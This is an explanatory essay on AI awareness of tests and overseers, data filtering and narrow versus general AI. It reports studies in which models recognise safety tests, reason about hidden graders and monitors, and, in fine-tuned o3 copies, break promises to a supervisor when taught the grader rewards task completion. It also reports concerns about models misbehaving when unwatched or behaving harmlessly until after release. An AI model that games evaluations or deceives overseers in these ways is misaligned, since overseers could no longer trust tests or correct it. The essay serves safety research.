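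The results depended on how the questions were worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind two sets of test tasks, it almost never identified them as tests. When they asked where the same tasks had come from, it usually did. A developer who had asked only about motives would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't recognize the tests. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The method also depends on models answering honestly, which nobody has verified.

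Some models mention tests unprompted. According to the same paper, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of doing this rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely separated tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

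A model can become more aware of tests and overseers even when its training contains no safety tests. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a part of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable. Over that training, the share of safety tests in which the model said it was being tested for safety rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about hidden tests, monitors and rewards, both in safety tests and in hard engineering tasks. The researchers saw almost no such reasoning in very simple coding tasks, so narrow work may give a model less occasion for it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, disputes how they read the model's reasoning.

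A model's writing is an incomplete guide to what it knows. In one test about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight appeared in 54.9% of samples late in this training but in only 2.7% after o3's later training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar finding about Claude Opus 4.8, whose internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training, which suggests that the representation had been helping it score well.

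Højmark and colleagues also tested whether models act on their beliefs about graders. They took copies of o3 saved at different points in training, all before any safety training, and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The copies had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. Copies from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For copies from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the experiment measured how strongly the model acted on them, not how accurate its own beliefs had been.

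### Knowing that overseers exist and predicting them

A system may know that somebody checks its work but have little idea who, when or by what standard. Deceiving overseers usually requires these details, and current models often get them wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that used the name "Redwood", after the research organisation Redwood Research, for nearly anything related to AI safety or testing. A model might also recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one.

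Other results suggest that models can have more precise knowledge of their overseers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood exactly what a safety test was for. But a model can know this without knowing which answers will pass or whether anyone will look at a particular answer. Mistakes about such details can also be harmful. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model whose good behaviour depends on being monitored may misbehave in real use if it wrongly believes that nobody is watching.

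*RubricWorld* (2026) presents a program that predicts how one kind of overseer, an automated grader, will react to a change in its marking instructions. The program learns from earlier changes and their measured effects, together with the grader's current scores and mistakes. It needs this record of past behavior, but not access to the grader's inner workings.

Reinforcement learning gives a system a similar record, since every reward shows how the overseer reacted to an attempt. A robot that has done thousands of repairs for the same inspector could learn to predict the inspector's verdicts even if it didn't know the inspector existed. If a pressure gauge determines whether each repair counts as a success, the robot will learn about the gauge instead, including any faults the gauge misses because its designer overlooked them.

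## Is withholding data more reliable than narrowing the task?

A developer can try to keep an AI ignorant of a fact by narrowing its task so that it doesn't need the fact, or by withholding the data it could learn the fact from. If the workshop robot would otherwise pick up the inspector's timetable from its training videos, its developers could cut the scenes that show the inspector. Withholding data works well for a bounded technical subject, and much better than trying to suppress the subject after training, but facts about overseers are harder to withhold.

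### How a filter works

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The text is far too long for people to read, so a filter has to be cheap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe one that removes biology that might help someone make a weapon:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
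2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 91% passed.
3. A small classifier, which had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the rest. The program removed those that scored above a threshold.

In the main part of pretraining, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier in one version of a shorter final stage, where it kept about half of the flagged documents from being removed. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

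They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, with and without filtering. Measuring ignorance was hard because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on general knowledge and common sense.

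The filtered models' ignorance also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's processing of a subject. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the scrambling, but did not teach the filtered models the missing biology.

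However, the filtered models could use hazardous facts as soon as someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer after reading the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from doing so, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a prompt containing the answer.

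This weakness matters a great deal for knowledge of overseers, because an AI encounters facts about them in its instructions, files and messages as it works. A robot that has never seen an inspector can still learn from a notice on the door that there will be an inspection at three.

### Finer filters and removable parts

Anthropic's first published results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. They also tried adding a second classifier, which had scored highest of all the classifiers on AI-written test documents. On real training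 data, the combined filter slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge, so a filter's score on test documents is evidently a poor guide to how well it will keep a model from learning hazardous material.

Filtering out whole documents can miss a few revealing sentences in an otherwise harmless one. The early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed single tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as models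 grew.

Another approach, knowledge localisation, lets a model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to parts that developers can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a network's units for one subject. Text labelled as that subject could change only those units, and the researchers set them to zero after training. This takes about 5% more computing power, but it works better when labels are missing. In a test where Spanish was the unwanted subject, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, the network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary network trained on about one million tokens of it. The unlabelled text had mostly changed the reserved units, because these already specialised in Spanish.

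*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects at once, including virology and cybersecurity, and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. When no labels were missing, deleting a part of the model worked about as well as filtering the data. When half the labels were missing, the model with deleted parts predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that was 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one that was 85% of the way through.

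Developers have to start early for this to work. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that already has it. Controlling which parts could learn from new hazardous text was not enough by itself. The model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the removable parts were deleted, because the original parts had retained that knowledge.

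It is unclear how much companies use these methods. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied Roland and colleagues' method to its production models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for a model that anyone can download. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big companies reveal almost nothing about their filtering.

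### What ignorance costs

The theorems on forced knowledge imply that if a task forces an agent to know something, withholding that knowledge must either make the agent worse at the task or fail because the agent learns it some other way. If the task doesn't force the knowledge, withholding it may barely affect performance.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the costs of withholding medicine from models with about a billion parameters. They compared filtering with a method that also suppresses the subject. Every 50 training steps, this method takes one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting medical documents. The first three columns show how much each method raised the model's loss (its penalty for giving the right answer a low probability). The last shows how many tokens of medical papers the model then needed to predict such papers as well as an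 unfiltered model:

| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2,090,000 |

Consistent with the theory, document filtering barely reduced performance on general questions, which rarely depend on medicine, and reduced it more in biology, which overlaps with medicine. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed only the biology articles from Wikipedia. Their model got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science but better at history and culture, because it was trained with the same computing power on fewer subjects.

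But a drop in performance can't prove that a task requires the missing knowledge, since a better method of removing it might avoid the drop. Both filters in the table raised the medical loss about three times as much as the biology loss, whereas suppression raised it seven times as much. Some of the damage to biology therefore came from the way the filters worked. Finding no drop is more informative, because a single model that does a task well without some knowledge proves that the task doesn't require it. *Deep Ignorance* shows this for hazardous biology and the general tests used on its models.

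The last column is relevant to the other possibility, that the system learns the knowledge some other way. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, but Shilov and colleagues' filtered model needed at least 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, so the figure depends heavily on the test. Glarou and Jaggi's models had trained on educational web pages, and a little practice with the style of medical papers may have closed much of the gap. Still, filtering pretraining data can't withhold what later training supplies. If a developer removes the inspector from the robot's videos but then rewards only repairs that pass inspection, the reward would favour robots that notice the inspector, as in the earlier example.

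### Recovering a fact from hints

A model may also infer a withheld fact from the remaining data. For example, a filter might delete every statement that the inspector comes on Tuesdays but keep the canteen's orders, which include one extra lunch each Tuesday, because no word list would flag a lunch order.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested fine-tuning on scattered clues in five tasks. The fine-tuned models could state the implied fact without writing out any reasoning, sometimes even when a model given the examples in its prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o later did better than GPT-4o mini.

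Models can learn about their own training without reading about it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* reports that models fine-tuned only on examples of a behaviour could describe that behaviour. Even if a developer deletes every document about how a model is trained, the training itself is still evidence the model can learn from.

The scaling results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Roland and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. They suggest that a small model's skill at virology is mostly general skill with language, which it can learn from any text, while a large model also learns facts that appear only in virology papers. Those facts are hard to infer from text on other subjects. The inspector's timetable is easier to infer because it leaves traces in the canteen, the car park and the repair log. The researchers' largest model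 was also small by current standards, and they measured how well it predicted text, not what it could work out given time to reason.

When Roland and colleagues summarised their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models could derive it again. The reply was that deriving it takes extra computing power, and that a developer who runs the model can watch for someone feeding it the necessary material. This answer is reasonable for biological weapons, where a user has to supply a great deal of virology, but weaker for facts about overseers, because the model's ordinary work may include the hints it needs to derive them.

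### Facts about people

Hazardous biology is well suited to filtering because the documents that contain it are few and use distinctive words. Knowledge of how people judge, overlook and forgive things is harder to filter out because it appears in texts as varied as novels, reviews, arguments about football and court reports.

Suppose a training set has 500 billion tokens, and a filter catches 98% of what it is meant to remove. If 1% of the text concerns hazardous biology, the filter misses 100 million tokens. If 60% of the text reveals something about how people think, the filter misses 6 billion tokens and removes more than half of the training set. These percentages are invented for illustration. The main difficulty would remain even with a better classifier, because a model trained without text that reveals how people think would lack much of what makes a language model useful.

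Filters for personal information already exist, but they leave in general knowledge about how people behave. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting sensitive details that identify individuals from all of a model's pretraining data. A model that doesn't know anyone's address can still know that tired people check work less carefully. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors might misuse safety methods, notes that word lists can remove particular facts or events fairly easily, while abstract ideas and viewpoints require more sophisticated filters.

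O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. Knowledge of people falls between the two cases, because it is knowledge but doesn't come from a small part of the data.

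Some facts about overseers are more like hazardous biology, because they appear in a small and recognisable body of text made up of papers on how to monitor AI systems, descriptions of safety tests and accounts of tricks that fooled them. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research that describes effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work to measure how much discussion of AI safety, including test procedures, there is in popular training sets. The aim is to train models without it and see how their behaviour changes. Such a filter might hide how a particular monitor works, but it would not hide that people check things, and a capable model could guess much of the rest.

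A narrower task would let developers withhold more. A model that talks to the public has to know how people react, so removing that knowledge would make it worse at its job. A model that only designs alloys doesn't need that knowledge, and its developers could train it from scratch on measurements, simulations and chemistry. They would have to judge its alloys by laboratory tests as far as possible, because the model would learn something about engineers from every rating an engineer gave it.

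## Can narrow systems compete with general ones?

A company that trains an alloy designer only on measurements and chemistry will probably abandon it if a rival's general model designs better alloys for less money. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two ways a safe system can fail to compete. A proposal lacks training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead would have to give up that lead to train the system. It lacks performance competitiveness if the finished system can't do the jobs people would otherwise give to a general AI. The alloy designer might be cheap to train and still lack performance competitiveness, because it can't also deal with customers.

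### STEM AI

In STEM AI, one of the eleven proposals, developers train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modeling anything else, including people.

Hubinger left STEM AI's training competitiveness open, since it depends on how hard scientific problems are for current methods compared with language or robotics. He was more worried about performance, because a system confined to science would have far fewer uses. But he thought advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything other forms of AI could offer. For someone who wants AI mainly to cure diseases, STEM AI might be an acceptable substitute for a more general system.

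STEM AI would do badly at helping to make the next AI safe. Hubinger argued that, unlike the other ten proposals, it can't do alignment research, because its safety comes from never thinking about people. Its inventions might make dangerous general AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger's argument may be too pessimistic, because some safety research, such as recovering the street map inside a neural network trained on taxi rides, is largely mathematical. Hubinger also pointed out that a system limited to scientific problems might still create other models without that limit.

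### How much must an AI know about what people want?

Shah doubted that an AI could avoid modelling people without losing a lot of performance. He argued that each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the remaining ways an AI could behave, so twenty bits leave about one in a million. The most useful AI will therefore be the one that gets the most bits and interprets them correctly, but an AI that knows this much about what people want can also model them. He thought most safety methods that seem to work without human models had been shown to be safe but not yet shown to be useful.

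The argument is convincing for a personal assistant, whose users rarely say everything they want. It is weaker when people can state a goal exactly. A mathematician can write down a theorem in a few lines, and a program can check the proof, however long it is. Most of the information needed to identify the right proof comes from mathematics. A testing machine can also identify the strongest alloy. Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but he expected their usefulness to be limited.

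### Learning from human text

A language model can learn by predicting the enormous number of proofs, programs and explanations that people have written. A developer who excludes most human writing has to find examples elsewhere. In 2020, Hubinger expected imitating human language to be a competitive way to train systems for general decision-making, though not for fine motor control.

A general model also spreads its training cost over many jobs. Suppose one costs $1 billion to train and does 1,000 jobs equally well. That is $1 million per job, which a developer who trains a separate model for each job has to match. A small model can be trained for that amount if its data are cheap, but not if it must first learn language.

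### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will replace such tools with agents, which act on their own.

Part of the argument is that human approval limits how fast a system can make decisions. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes, and the person accounts for more than half of it. Making the AI even faster can't bring the total below one minute. As the AI gets faster, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

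Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study and how long to think learns more from the same resources. An agent can do what a tool does by taking no other action, provided it has enough experience to know when to refrain. In chess, teams of people and programs once benefited from human judgement, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

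Neither argument shows that a narrow system must lose to a general one, since an agent can be narrow, like a self-driving car, and a tool can be general, like a chatbot that only answers questions. But companies are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same pressure lengthens an AI's horizon and removes people who might have noticed a problem. Developers also have less control over what an agent learns when it chooses its own data.

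### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. Many systems would each provide a service, such as translation or engineering design, and some would develop new services. In an EA Global (2018) talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role in the name as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". The collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, while the agents within it would be products with particular jobs.

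Drexler argued that a single agent would have to combine many unrelated skills and would offer no compelling advantage in return. He later acknowledged that language models had weakened this argument, because one model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Developers can make specialised services by adapting such a model.

His services perform narrow tasks, but they don't have to be ignorant. He cites machine translation as a job that a system can do safely even if it knows almost everything about the world. He also wants services to use detailed models of what people approve of. So the commercial success of comprehensive AI services would not show that ignorant systems can compete.

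### Language models that specialise

Most specialised language models start as general ones, and recent comparisons mostly favour the models that stayed general. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can reason about images from real experiments. Four science models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general ones. The best science model scored 29.0%, beating several mid-ranking general models. The models differed in size and training, so specialisation may not explain the gap.

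*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two more closely matched models, both from the same family. The medically fine-tuned one did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. Fine-tuning had made it rely too heavily on the parts that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge. In *MedMeta* (2026), a medical model did better than its general counterpart at drawing conclusions from memory, but the two did not differ significantly when both had access to the relevant studies.

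General models can also catch up with narrow ones without specialising. *ELBench* (2026) found that, through ordinary updates, general models had matched or passed two strong education models within months of those models' release. Much teaching material is public, so a better general model may already have learned most of what specialisation would add. *PsychePass* (2026) compared models as therapists and found that general models such as GPT-5.2 led every counselling model by a wide margin, although the counselling models were competitive on empathy.

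The case for small specialised models is stronger where money or computing power is short. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, further trained general models on medical text for use in German-speaking countries. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a 24-billion-parameter general model about 3.5-fold. The original win rate must have been below 29%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%, so the smaller model may still have lost most comparisons. But a hospital might accept slightly worse answers from a model it can afford to run on its own computers.

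That cost advantage can disappear quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than three months earlier.

These comparisons show that fine-tuning is often not worthwhile. They don't test the value of keeping a model ignorant of people, because the fine-tuned models began as general ones and probably still know a lot about people. A fairer test would use systems that have never learned about people.

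### Mathematics and coding

Mathematics should suit STEM AI better than any other field, because the problems are exact and a computer can check the answers. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35. The problems were different each year, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

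In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's general model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner the evening before whether this was still several years away.

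The proof shows that a general model can do the work that Hubinger hoped to get from a narrow one. It doesn't show that the work required knowledge of people, and a system trained only on mathematics might have found the same proof. But nobody has a strong commercial reason to build that system when a general model can do the same work and other tasks too. A proof checker is a narrow program that contains no information about people, and it makes a general model's work safer to use because it checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

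The leading coding agents are general models too. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led an index of coding agents with 70 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 67, about the same as three other general models. The results don't include a model trained only on code, so they don't show how general models compare with specialised ones. A code-only model would have a harder job than a theorem prover, because customers describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave much of it unsaid.

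### Proteins and weather

Narrow systems have done best where the data are measurements rather than text. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It was trained on known protein structures and sequences, which contain nothing about how people judge or check an AI. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. That year, AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

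Narrow systems also do well in weather forecasting. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about four decades of weather data, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single chip. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one.

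GraphCast was competing with a physics simulation, and AlphaFold's best-known wins were over other specialised methods, so these results don't measure how either system compares with a general model. They do show that a system can be excellent and commercially useful without knowing anything about people. In any case, a general model could use AlphaFold or GraphCast, or train a similar system, rather than try to replace it.

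Both systems only predict, and people decide which proteins or storms matter and what to do about them. A company that wants an AI to run a drug project from start to finish needs more than AlphaFold.

### Robots

Narrow systems long seemed safe from general competitors in robotics, because so little human text explains how to move a joint. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

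GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Handling ordinary household objects was much harder. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

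Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares language models with systems built for robots. Its index rates robot controllers by how often they outscore one another on the same tests. By late November 2026, language models held the top two places. The leader, Astra, had odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, a model built for robots that had led the index in October 2024. The previous leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had odds of about 50 to 1 against π0, and the four leaders before it were near 20 to 1.

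The language models were ahead but still impractical. On a set of real robots, the best model completed a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115. A factory that repeats one movement thousands of times a day can't pay that much. Playground projects that the cost would fall to $12 within a year if progress since September continued, but three months is a short period to base a one-year prediction on.

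Astra's lead may not come from generality alone. Its rating was 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of beating any given rival by about nine. Playground suspects that companies are fine-tuning their models for robots, though public results can't confirm this. If so, specialised training still helps, but the companies are adding it to a general model instead of building a separate narrow one.

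Combining a narrow system with a general one often works better than using either alone. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot paired Astra with π0.5, a later version of π0. Astra corrected the target and brought the gripper into position, then π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of gripper tasks. Working alone, Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand when it had to move an object within the hand.

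### When narrow parts work together

Parts with coarse world models can together hold a fine one. This matters if combinations of systems perform best, because a developer might hope to build one safely from coarse parts alone. Suppose one program predicts only the machine and another predicts only the inspector. The first gives a repair a 0.8 chance of success, and the second gives an absent inspector a 0.2 chance of arriving. Multiplying the two gives 0.16, the fine model's probability that the repair works and the inspector arrives. Because the machine and the inspector don't affect each other, all 32 numbers in the fine model can be calculated this way from the two programs.

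The theorem of Richens and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It applies to a policy, whether one network or fifty programs produce it. If a collection of services can achieve every goal up to some depth, its parts must together encode the transition probabilities, including those that involve overseers.

Dividing the knowledge between programs can still help. If the repair program never receives the other program's predictions, it can't time its careless repairs for when the inspector is away. Developers can also read the messages between programs, which is easier than interpreting the inside of a large network. The protection depends on the part of the system that decides which program to use and what information to give it. A fixed script that calls the same programs in the same order needs very little knowledge. A coordinator that accepts any request needs broad knowledge, because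 it has to work out what the user wants and predict what each service will deliver.

Developers now often give the coordinator's job to a general language model. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a previously trained controller. *Robot-Use Agents* anticipates that such models will soon be able to operate any physical robot, as they already operate digital tools, though they respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Having a language model supervise a narrow controller keeps the controller's skill and puts a system with knowledge about people in charge.

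The coordinator could also be a person, as it already is when scientists choose which proteins to give AlphaFold. The system as a whole then learns nothing about overseers that the person didn't already know. But the person becomes the slowest part of the process, and Gwern expects competition to put the most pressure on that part.

### Changing the terms of competition

A narrow system only has to compete with the rivals that the law allows. Shah thought developers could manage without human models if they coordinated very strongly across the world, or if one developer got so far ahead that it had no serious rivals. He considered the second particularly unlikely. Two proposals would use the law to bring about the worldwide coordination.

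Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most serious risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants their makers to face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they were careful. A system that lacks one of the three properties would qualify for a "safe harbour" with ordinary liability. A self-driving car would qualify because it is narrow, as would a capable general system that mostly can't act on its own.

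In an invented example, a general agent would earn a company $100 million a year more than a set of narrow tools, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would do better with the tools. Liability has less effect on a company that would go bankrupt long before paying $20 billion. Aguirre's proposal also includes personal criminal liability in some cases and lets judges halt dangerous work.

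Aguirre would also limit computing. No more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations could go into any model's output, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Governments could enforce these limits through the few companies that make advanced chips. Aguirre admits that better algorithms could make the limits obsolete. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a task that took 10²⁷ operations would take about 10²⁵ five years later. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and he thinks an international agreement could work only after at least the United States and China had each decided against building superintelligence.

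The safe harbour for narrow systems doesn't fully serve a developer who relies on an AI's ignorance, because a company could fine-tune a broad model for one job and call the product narrow even though the model still knows about its overseers. A regulator would have to establish what the system could do outside its job, but a system that fails a test may still have the knowledge to pass it.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would restrict long-term planning instead of breadth. They argue that a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes one way a test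 could fail, in which an agent behaves harmlessly until a date after its release. It would base regulation on how autonomously an agent operates.

A ban on long-term planning is hard to define. A model trained to predict one word at a time can still plan, and the same model may answer a single question for one customer and work unsupervised for hours for another. Deciding whether an agent is capable enough to fall under the ban would also require tests, which Cohen, Kolt and colleagues themselves distrust. A limit on resources avoids this difficulty because a regulator can apply it before training begins, but better algorithms would weaken that limit too.

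Both proposals could help narrow systems by removing some of their strongest competitors, but neither requires an AI to be ignorant. Aguirre's would allow a passive system that knows everything about its overseers, and the ban on long-term planning would allow a system with the same knowledge that plans only for the short term.

Neither had become law by December 2026. Aguirre criticises the European Union's 2024 AI Act for not treating artificial general intelligence as an unacceptable risk. He also notes that the Act can restrict only what companies offer in Europe, not what they develop elsewhere. He expects governments to accept limits like his only after an intense public campaign or a disaster caused by AI.
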